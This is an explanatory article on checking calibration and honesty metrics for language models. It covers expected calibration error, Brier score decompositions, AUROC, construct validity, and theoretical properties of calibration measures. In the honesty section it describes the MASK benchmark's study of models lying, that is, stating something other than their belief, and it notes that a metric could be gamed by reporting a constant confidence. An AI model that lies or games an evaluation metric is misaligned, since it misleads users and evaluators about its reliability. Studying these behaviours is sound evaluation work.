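# How to check a calibration or honesty metric before trusting its numbers

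## What these metrics measure and what it means to validate one

A calibration metric summarises in one number how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. An honesty metric measures how often a model asserts what it believes and, in some versions, how readily it admits that it does not know. Researchers apply both to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. People who ask a chatbot legal or medical questions can seldom check the answers, and would like to know when to doubt them. But when Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, they found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration figure.

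Honesty scores and calibration errors can both mislead. A model may earn a high honesty score because it knows many facts, or a low calibration error because the test was small. Validating a metric means gathering evidence on whether its scores reflect the property it is named for.

### Confidence and where it comes from

Here, confidence means a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer is correct. A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of its answers with confidence p is correct. This is written P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper drew attention to calibration by comparing two image classifiers. The average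 confidence of a small, older network was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but markedly overconfident.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than any single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

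An image classifier outputs a probability for every label, so researchers can read its confidence directly. With a language model, they have to choose among several possible sources of confidence.

The oldest kind of confidence score uses the model's own token probabilities. An LLM assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer: p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × …, where x is the question. Long answers get tiny products, so researchers usually correct for length, for instance by taking the mean of the token probabilities, as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) does for one of its baselines. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the option letter is enough. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and takes the probability that the next token is "True" rather than "False".

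Confidence can also come from a percentage the model states. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. This method works on any chatbot, including those whose developers keep token probabilities private, but it requires small decisions, such as how to score a reply with no usable answer. *ConfidenceBench* recorded such replies as a random option at 25%, because dropping refusals would have favored the models that refuse the hardest questions.

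Self-consistency estimates confidence from agreement among repeated answers, so it requires neither a stated number nor access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the model the same question several times (ten in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*) and calculates the share of samples that match the answer being evaluated. If seven of ten samples give the same date for a battle, that date gets a confidence of 0.7. Models also hedge in words, such as "probably" or "I may be wrong", which researchers must convert into numbers before applying any metric.

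These sources of confidence do not agree with one another. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that token-based confidence was the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers, confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than mean token probability, which had a calibration error of 0.537 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's explanation is that token probabilities in running text mostly reflect how fluent the text is. Stated percentages have defects too. Models in the same experiments tended to give multiples of five, and in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a comparison of confidence signals, GPT-4.1-mini gave a readable percentage on only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the source of the confidence.

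Every calibration metric needs a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. For free-text answers, the verdict comes from a correctness function, which can be a string-matching rule, a program, or another model acting as judge. Any mistakes this function makes directly affect the score.

### Three scores for the same hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 40 of those answers are correct. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6, and 30 are correct.

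Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total number of answers. The gap is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 in the upper bin and |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 in the lower, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

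The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It uses no bins. The 40 correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 10 wrong ones 0.81 each; the 30 correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.205.

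AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 70 correct and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 of them, and 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000 are ties. AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

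Keeping the answers fixed and changing only the confidences brings out how differently the metrics behave.

| Confidence on the two groups of 50 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.62 |

ECE measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Suppose a model answers 80% of one group of questions correctly and 60% of another group of the same size. ECE is zero if the model reports 0.8 confidence for the first group and 0.6 for the second. It is also zero if the model reports 0.7 for every question, even though this hides the difference between the two groups.

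AUROC measures whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Lowering every confidence by 0.2 triples the ECE in the table but doesn't change AUROC. Good ranking is enough for a user who wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer, even if the confidences are inflated, but deciding whether an 80% chance is good enough to act on requires accurate confidences. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside the other two metrics because a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate its successes from its failures.

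The Brier score measures more broadly how far the confidences were from what happened, and both faults raise it. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.17. Some researchers therefore treat it as a calibration score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that lower values indicate better calibration, and they compare each model with someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25%, for an expected score of 0.1875. Five of their 15 models did worse, and so does the model in the example, which gets 70% of its answers right. But the guesser is perfectly calibrated, so its score comes entirely from the uncertainty of the outcomes, which a three-part split of the Brier score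 separates from calibration.

### The error one wants and the error one computes

The figure of 0.05 describes 100 particular answers. A developer usually wants the true calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the actual chance of being correct across the whole population of questions the test was sampled from. Guo and colleagues write it as E[ |P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) − p| ] and explain why nobody can compute it from a finite test. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so few answers share exactly the same value, and a single answer is not enough to estimate a frequency. Wang (2023) draws the same conclusion in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*. ECE works around the problem by grouping answers with similar confidence into bins, which gives an estimate of the true error. In a footnote to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs,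 Cain and colleagues prefer to read the E in ECE as "Estimated" instead of "Expected", because ECE, unlike the true error, is not a proper expectation.

This distinction matters at ordinary sample sizes because even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a nonzero ECE. Suppose the model in the example were perfectly calibrated, with a true chance of 0.9 of being right on one group and 0.6 on the other. Its ECE would be zero only if it got exactly 45 of the first 50 and 30 of the other 50 right, which happens about 2% of the time. Its average ECE over many tests of this size would be about 0.044, so an ECE of 0.05 alone is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get on average. The counts behind the ECE are a little more informative. A model with a true chance of 0.9 would get 40 or fewer out of 50 right about once in forty tests.

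Both chance and the choice of bins can cause error in the estimate. Roelofs and colleagues show with simulated data that the choice of bins can push the estimate above or below the true value. These errors can be measured because the true calibration error is well defined. One can build artificial cases where its value is known and see how close an estimator comes. More data does not fix a faulty correctness function, however. If a judge model marks one right answer in ten as wrong, a larger test will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

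### Honesty and accuracy

With honesty, even the target can't be observed directly, because one of the things being compared is a belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model states, what it believes, and what is true. Honesty is agreement between statement and belief, and accuracy is agreement between belief and fact. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

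One of their test propositions concerns the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%. Suppose someone asks a model to draft a press statement that mentions the rate, and the model gives a figure, whether right or wrong, in order to be believed.

| Belief | Statement | Honest? | Accurate? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | yes | yes | yes |
| 4% | 4% | yes | no | no |
| 11.4% | 4% | no | yes | no |
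| 4% | 11.4% | no | no | yes |

Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%. A model that believes 4% and writes 4% is making an honest error, while a model that believes 11.4% and writes 4% is lying. A test that compares only statements with facts marks both wrong in the same way. It also gives full credit to a model that believes 4% and writes 11.4%, even though that model misstated its belief. Ren and colleagues argue that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as honesty evaluations, which makes a better-informed model appear more honest.

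Calling a consistent answer a belief is a working definition, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether LLMs believe anything in the human sense. The meaning of honesty is also disputed. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical treatment, argues that current AI research uses too thin a notion of it. On its account, honesty depends on trust and social role, and because the social role of AI systems is unsettled, so are the norms of honesty that apply to them. Two research groups could therefore build honesty metrics that disagree without either making a technical mistake. For example, they could score abstention differently, because a model that declines to answer hasn't lied, but whether it was honest depends on whether it knew the answer.

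*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines faithful calibration as agreement between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence. This doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct. A model with an internal confidence of 0.95 that writes "almost certainly" is faithful even if such answers are right only half the time, which would make it very poorly calibrated. The score is 0.5 if the wording is unrelated to the internal confidence and 1 if the two align perfectly.

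### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of measuring things they couldn't observe long before computer scientists did. For example, they can't observe a person's anxiety directly to check a questionnaire against it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a postulated attribute a construct, and argued that a test needs construct validation whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property it is named after.

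Their worked example concerns a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) This shows directly how well X predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might equally measure academic ambition. They therefore add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should correlate with ambition. The positive and near-zero correlations together support the anxiety interpretation.

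Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two parts of that pattern. A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't closely track something else. Getting the same result when a test is repeated shows only reliability, and a metric can be fully reliable while measuring the wrong property.

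One of Campbell and Fiske's examples, from 1934 data, concerns honesty. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer-rated honesty correlated 0.12 with honesty on the word test, but 0.74 with peer-rated courtesy and 0.78 with peer-rated school drive, nearly as high as the reliability of the honesty rating itself (0.80). The peer ratings mostly measured something that wasn't specific to honesty. Campbell and Fiske attribute this largely to method, since scores obtained in the same way tend to be similar whatever trait they are meant to measure.

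The same thing happens with AI benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank the models alike. In several groups of safety benchmarks that shared a concept, such as bias or refusal, correlations were often weak and sometimes near zero or negative. In a subset chosen to separate concept from format (multiple choice, exact match or a judge model), sharing either one predicted similar rankings, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. One widely reported bias score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

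Weak agreement between metrics is ambiguous, though. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate, either test may be at fault, or the idea of the construct may be. Desai and colleagues don't treat their weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. Strong agreement can also be hard to interpret. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that model size predicts LLM performance so well that the "abilities" standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for size. Two honesty metrics could therefore agree merely because large models do well on both. So the first alternative explanation to rule out for a calibration or honesty metric is that it measures accuracy.

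A metric can be validated even against an imperfect standard. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, then came to trust thermometers over touch once the readings proved more regular and a theory of heat explained them. Human labels of honest and dishonest answers may likewise serve as a provisional standard.

Researchers have checked calibration and honesty metrics by several routes:

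- algebra and proof, to establish what a formula rewards;
- scoring simple strategies, such as always abstaining, to see whether they do well when they should not;
- simulations in which the true calibration error is known;
- comparisons across models, to see whether a score merely follows accuracy;
- re-scoring the same models with other graders, question wordings or metrics;
- comparison with human labels, with models' own reports of having lied, and with beliefs known in advance;
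- tests of whether a better score leads to better decisions.

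## Splitting the Brier score into its parts

The model in the 100-answer example has a Brier score of 0.205. The score depends on how far the model's confidences are from its accuracy, how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and how many questions the model gets right. Meteorologists, who needed to grade probability forecasts for rain, worked out the algebra that separates these influences. The standard version comes from Murphy (1973), *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, where "probability score" means the Brier score.

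### Deriving the three terms

Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group k has nₖ answers, confidence pₖ and accuracy aₖ. A share aₖ of its answers are correct and contribute (1 − pₖ)² each, and the rest contribute pₖ² each. The mean squared error within the group is therefore

aₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

On the right, (pₖ − aₖ)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The remainder, aₖ(1 − aₖ), is what the group would still score if the model reported exactly aₖ. Averaging this remainder over all groups gives ā(1 − ā) minus the variance of the group accuracies, where ā is the overall accuracy, because the mean of a set of squares exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. The whole score is then

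Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability here measures calibration, not repeatability, and confusingly, a high value means poor calibration. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

In the example, the group at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8, the group at 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.6, and overall accuracy is 0.7. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.005, resolution is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010, and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, which matches the Brier score. Reliability is in squared units, so its square root, about 0.07, is the figure to compare with the ECE of 0.05.

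*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gives a shorter way to derive the same terms, by comparing the model with two hypothetical forecasters. One replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group (0.8 or 0.6), and the other always reports the overall accuracy (0.7). Their Brier scores, 0.200 and 0.210, appear in the table of alternative confidences. Reliability is how much the model's score would improve if it switched to the group accuracies (0.205 − 0.200 = 0.005). Resolution is how much better the group accuracies score than the constant forecast (0.210 − 0.200 = 0.010), and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score (0.210).

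### Better scores without better calibration

Only one of the three terms measures calibration, so a model can improve its Brier score through the other two. Each row below describes a model that answers two groups of 50 questions.

| Confidence (correct answers out of 50) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (40) and 0.6 (30), the original | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.05 |
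| 1.0 (45) and 0.5 (25) | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 (45) and 0.7 (35) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 (48) and 0.6 (22) | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.16 |

The model with confidences of 1.0 and 0.5 separates its good answers from its bad ones more sharply than the original does, and the model with confidences of 1.0 and 0.7 answers more questions correctly. Neither is better calibrated than the original. The model in the last row is much worse calibrated than the original but still has a clearly better Brier score.

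The same pattern appears in real forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) split the scores of four methods of predicting rain in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in 2016. A purely statistical method scored 0.206, and a weather model's statistically corrected forecasts scored 0.232. Their reliability terms were almost equal, at 0.017 and 0.018, so nearly all of the difference came from resolution. The uncorrected weather model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had the second-best resolution of the four but a reliability term of 0.066. It scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the average frequency of rain every day.

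All four methods in Niamey predicted the same rain, so the uncertainty term was 0.244 for each. When a language model estimates the chance that its own answer is correct, the term depends on the model's accuracy. It is 0.21 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9, and it is largest at 0.5, where it is 0.25. Two models that take the same test can therefore have different uncertainty terms, which matters when comparing their Brier scores.

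This is why the random guesser in *ConfidenceBench* gets a better Brier score than the model in the example, even though the model is right far more often and has some resolution. The guesser's accuracy of 25% is further from one half than the model's 70%, so its uncertainty term, 0.25 × 0.75, is smaller. Above an accuracy of one half, knowing more lowers the Brier score, and lower is better. That is a reason to ask whether Brier scores follow general ability, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked about safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing*.

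The split also shows what a developer can repair afterwards. Recalibration replaces each confidence with a corrected value that depends only on that confidence, for instance by turning every 0.9 into 0.8. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that even the best recalibration can remove only the reliability term. In one of its examples, half of the cases have a 0.9 chance of a positive outcome, the other half have a 0.1 chance, and the forecaster reports 0.5 for all of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is unavoidable and 0.16 comes from not distinguishing the two kinds of case. Recalibration wouldn't reduce the 0.16, because it would leave every 0.5 unchanged. Murphy's terms alone can't reveal this loss, since resolution would also be zero if every case really had a 0.5 chance.

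### What binning does to the identity

The derivation requires all answers in a group to have exactly the same confidence. Stated percentages are easy to group this way because they tend to be multiples of five. Token probabilities can take any value, so researchers usually sort them into bins and use the average confidence in each bin as pₖ. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score.

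Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

Here V is the average squared distance between a confidence and the mean confidence in its bin, and C is twice the average within-bin covariance between confidence and correctness. Both are zero when all predictions in each bin have the same confidence.

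Putting all 100 answers of the example into one bin shows the size of the effect. The average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7, so reliability is 0.0025, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is still 0.210. These give 0.2125, which is higher than the actual Brier score of 0.205. Every confidence is 0.15 away from the mean, so V is 0.0225. C is positive, at 0.03, because the more confident answers were correct more often. Adding V and subtracting C gives the correct score.

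Stephenson and his coauthors measured the discrepancy on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the three-term sum exceeded it by up to 25%. The extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank as the number of bins grew.

Anyone who wants only three terms has to add the other two to one of them. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution because, they argue, a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove them. In the one-bin example this leaves reliability at 0.0025. Siegert calculates reliability as the difference between the original and recalibrated scores, which adds the two terms to reliability instead. With one bin, the recalibrated forecaster always reports 0.7 and scores 0.210, which is worse than the model's own 0.205, so reliability is −0.005. In such cases Siegert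 concludes that the recalibration is no use and keeps the original confidences, which makes reliability zero. The same hundred answers can have a reliability of 0.005, 0.0025 or 0, depending on the grouping and the convention.

### Small samples inflate the reliability term

More bins reduce this discrepancy but make another problem worse. A group's observed accuracy aₖ differs by chance from the true probability cₖ that its answers are correct, with a variance of cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ. This variance adds to the expected squared gap:

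E[(pₖ − aₖ)²] = (pₖ − cₖ)² + cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ

Weighting each group by nₖ/N cancels the nₖ, so the reliability term is too high, on average, by Σ cₖ(1 − cₖ) / N. For a perfectly calibrated model with 10 groups of 20 answers and an accuracy near 0.7 in each, the expected reliability term is 10 × 0.21 / 200 = 0.0105, about twice the 0.005 of the overconfident model in the example. With 200 answers in each group, it would be 0.00105. ECE has a similar bias, which simulations can measure.

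If every answer has a different confidence and forms its own group, each group's accuracy is 0 or 1, the reliability term equals the entire Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty. If the example's confidences differed from one another in the fourth decimal place, a program that grouped them by exact value would report a reliability of about 0.205 instead of 0.005.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard method overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty, and can err either way on resolution. They also proved that no decomposition can be entirely unbiased, and proposed one with smaller biases. It estimates the chance variation from the observed accuracies and subtracts it:

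corrected reliability = reliability − (1/N) Σ aₖ(1 − aₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

The sum leaves out groups with a single answer, because variance can't be estimated from one outcome. The correction subtracts the same amount from resolution as from reliability, then adds ā(1 − ā)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, so the total stays the same. In the example, the correction lowers reliability by 0.0041, and the split becomes 0.0009 − 0.0080 + 0.2121 = 0.2050.

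Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, related the bias to recalibration. The uncorrected terms give too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. In the example, they give 0.200, while the corrected terms give about 0.204. Bröcker's correction of the reliability term is the same as Ferro and Fricker's, according to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a study of medical classifiers that arrived at the same formula. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, brought the correction from meteorology into machine learning. They proved that with it the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of distinct confidence values, rather than with that number itself.

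A corrected value of 0.0009 doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. The group at 0.9 contributes 0.00337, but the group at 0.6, whose accuracy happened to match its confidence exactly, contributes −0.00245 and cancels most of that. The total can even be negative. A model whose confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 matched its observed accuracies would get −0.0041.

The correction also doesn't reduce random scatter. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 tests of 250 forecasts each, with a true reliability term of about 0.034. The standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.0012. But both had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across tests, so the correction lowered the mean squared error by only about 5%. Corrected or not, a reliability term from a few hundred answers needs an error bar, and Siegert gives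 formulas for one.

### Letting the data choose the bins

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The diagram is as sensitive to the choice of bins as the numbers are. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins for one method of forecasting rain in Niamey, and got three drastically different results.

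Their alternative is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises. The algorithm starts with the answers in order of confidence, each with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Wherever an accuracy is higher than the one after it, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average, repeating until no such pair remains. For example, if five answers have confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first and third are wrong, the accuracies start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The flat stretches serve as bins whose number and edges come from the data.

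Dimitriadis and colleagues then use these fitted accuracies as the recalibrated forecaster in Siegert's score differences. They prove that the three resulting terms always add up exactly and that neither reliability nor resolution can be negative. When the accuracies of Murphy's groups already rise with confidence, as in the 100-answer example, the terms match Murphy's. In simulations, their curve was closer to the truth than curves made with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins at every sample size they tried.

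Those simulations all used calibrated forecasts, for which accuracy rises with confidence. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression is suboptimal when the true curve goes down anywhere. For example, a chatbot might be right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence but only 60% of the time when it states 100%, with equal numbers of each. Murphy's terms are then a reliability of 0.085 and a resolution of 0.010. Isotonic regression pools the two groups at 0.7, which changes the terms to 0.075 and 0. The resulting curve is flat, so it doesn't show that the chatbot is less accurate when it states higher confidence.

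The method also doesn't remove the small-sample bias. The five answers above have a Brier score of 0.19 and their fitted accuracies score 0.10, so the reliability term is 0.09, even though five answers are almost no evidence. Because the estimated term is never negative and is sometimes positive by chance, it averages above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. To account for this, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far the curve would stray by chance if the model were calibrated. A curve that stays inside the band is not evidence of miscalibration, however large its reliability term is.

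### Is the calibration term free of bins?

The Brier score is computed without bins, but estimating its calibration part can still require an arbitrary bin count, as ECE does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical guide to fast decision models, calls the calibration part a "principled, binning-free alternative to ECE".

The formula just before this claim defines the Brier score's calibration term as the average of (p − ȳₚ)², where ȳₚ is the true probability of a positive outcome when the model reports p. Neither this formula nor the true calibration error uses bins. ECE uses them because ȳₚ is unknown in a finite test, and the Brier calibration term also depends on ȳₚ. Only the full Brier score can be computed without ȳₚ, and the table of four models shows that the full score is not a measure of calibration.

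Kumar and colleagues explain that if confidence can take any value, ȳₚ can't be estimated without assuming that it changes smoothly with p, which nobody can check in practice. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the model is far too confident on half of each bin and far too cautious on the other half. The errors cancel, so the binned error is zero, while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured an image classifier's calibration error on 25,000 photographs. It appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Their error measure is the square root of Murphy's reliability term, so that term was at least four times as large as it appeared with 15 bins.

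Some methods estimate ȳₚ without a chosen bin count, but each requires another assumption or setting. Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes it as an adaptive binning scheme. Logistic regression assumes a particular curve shape, and kernel smoothing needs a bandwidth, which has much the same effect as a bin width.

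Charpentier and Fernandes Machado sensibly recommend fitting the curve on separate data, because a flexible curve can match the data it was fitted to almost perfectly. Errors in the fit still affect the result. If the fit is right on average, the mean squared distance between the confidences and the fitted curve is too high, because it includes those errors. The improvement in Brier score on fresh answers is too low, because the same errors make the recalibrated confidences less accurate.

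The reliability term and ECE need bins in the same cases. If a model states only multiples of ten, its answers can be grouped by stated value, and neither metric needs bins. If its confidences are continuous, both need bins or a substitute. The reliability term is easier to correct for chance variation because it squares each gap. Chance variation adds a known amount to a squared gap, which Ferro and Fricker subtract with a one-line formula. The absolute gaps in ECE allow no such simple subtraction.

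## Proofs about which predictions a calibration measure rewards

On a finite test, chance variation raises the measured calibration error more for some forecasts than for others. Algebra shows that a forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities can expect a higher ECE than one who gives the same number every time.

The proofs concern forecasts of yes-or-no events. For a language model, the event is that its answer is correct, and the forecast is its confidence.

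### Zero error without any knowledge

A forecaster who always gives the same number can be perfectly calibrated, like a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in their survey of the theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that such a forecaster is as well calibrated as an ideal one who knows the true chance of every event.

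A developer could exploit this by replacing a language model's confidence in every answer with the same number, the model's accuracy on a similar set of questions.

Over the whole population, the ideal forecaster and the uninformative one both have zero calibration error. But their scores can differ on a finite test, and ECE often gives the uninformative forecaster the better score.

### A tiny change that moves ECE from 0 to almost one half

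ECE without bins groups forecasts by their exact value, so small changes in the forecasts can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu's example has two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the forecaster instead says 0.499 for the first case and 0.501 for the second, each value forms its own group with a gap of 0.499, so the ECE rises to 0.499.

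Grouping forecasts into bins doesn't fix this. With ten equal bins, the bin edge at 0.5 separates the two forecasts, so the ECE is still 0.499. With eleven, both forecasts land in the middle bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. The result can also depend on whether a program stores confidences to two decimal places or three.

The smooth calibration error avoids these jumps. Write pᵢ for the forecast of event i and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 or 0. The definition is

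smooth calibration error = max over w of | (1/N) Σ w(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) |

where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast. If w could be any such function, the maximum would be the unbinned ECE, because one could choose +1 wherever the event happens more often than forecast and −1 wherever it happens less often. The smooth version allows only weights that change no faster than the forecast itself. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can therefore differ by at most 0.002, and the error in the example is about 0.0005.

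A related measure, the distance to calibration, is roughly the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them calibrated. In this example, moving both forecasts back to 0.5 would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. The smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of a standard version of this distance. It is also continuous in the forecasts, and if they move by 0.01 on average, it changes by at most 0.02.

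### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Theorists have settled on three properties that they want from a calibration measure. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, define them for a batch test, in which the forecaster makes all the forecasts before learning any outcome:

- A measure is complete if the expected error of every calibrated forecaster goes to zero as the sample grows.
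- It is sound if the expected error of every miscalibrated forecaster stays above zero.
- It is truthful if, whatever the true chances are, a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting them.

"Truthful" here describes the measure, not the forecaster or the model. It means what "proper" means for a scoring rule, but applied to a score for a whole set of forecasts.

The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who says 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated yet scores 0.25 however long the test. Unbinned ECE is also not complete, but for a different reason. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly will almost never give the same number twice, so each forecast is alone in its group. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which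 differs from the forecast by at least 1/3.

The gap in this example averages about 0.48, and more data does not reduce it. A forecaster who says 0.5 for everyone has an expected ECE of about 0.04 with 100 events and 0.004 with 10,000. Even a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who always says 0.51 gets a far lower ECE than the one who reports the exact chances.

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
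|---|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | no | yes | no |
| ECE with a fixed set of bins | yes | no | no |
| ECE with bins that multiply slowly as the sample grows | yes | yes | no |
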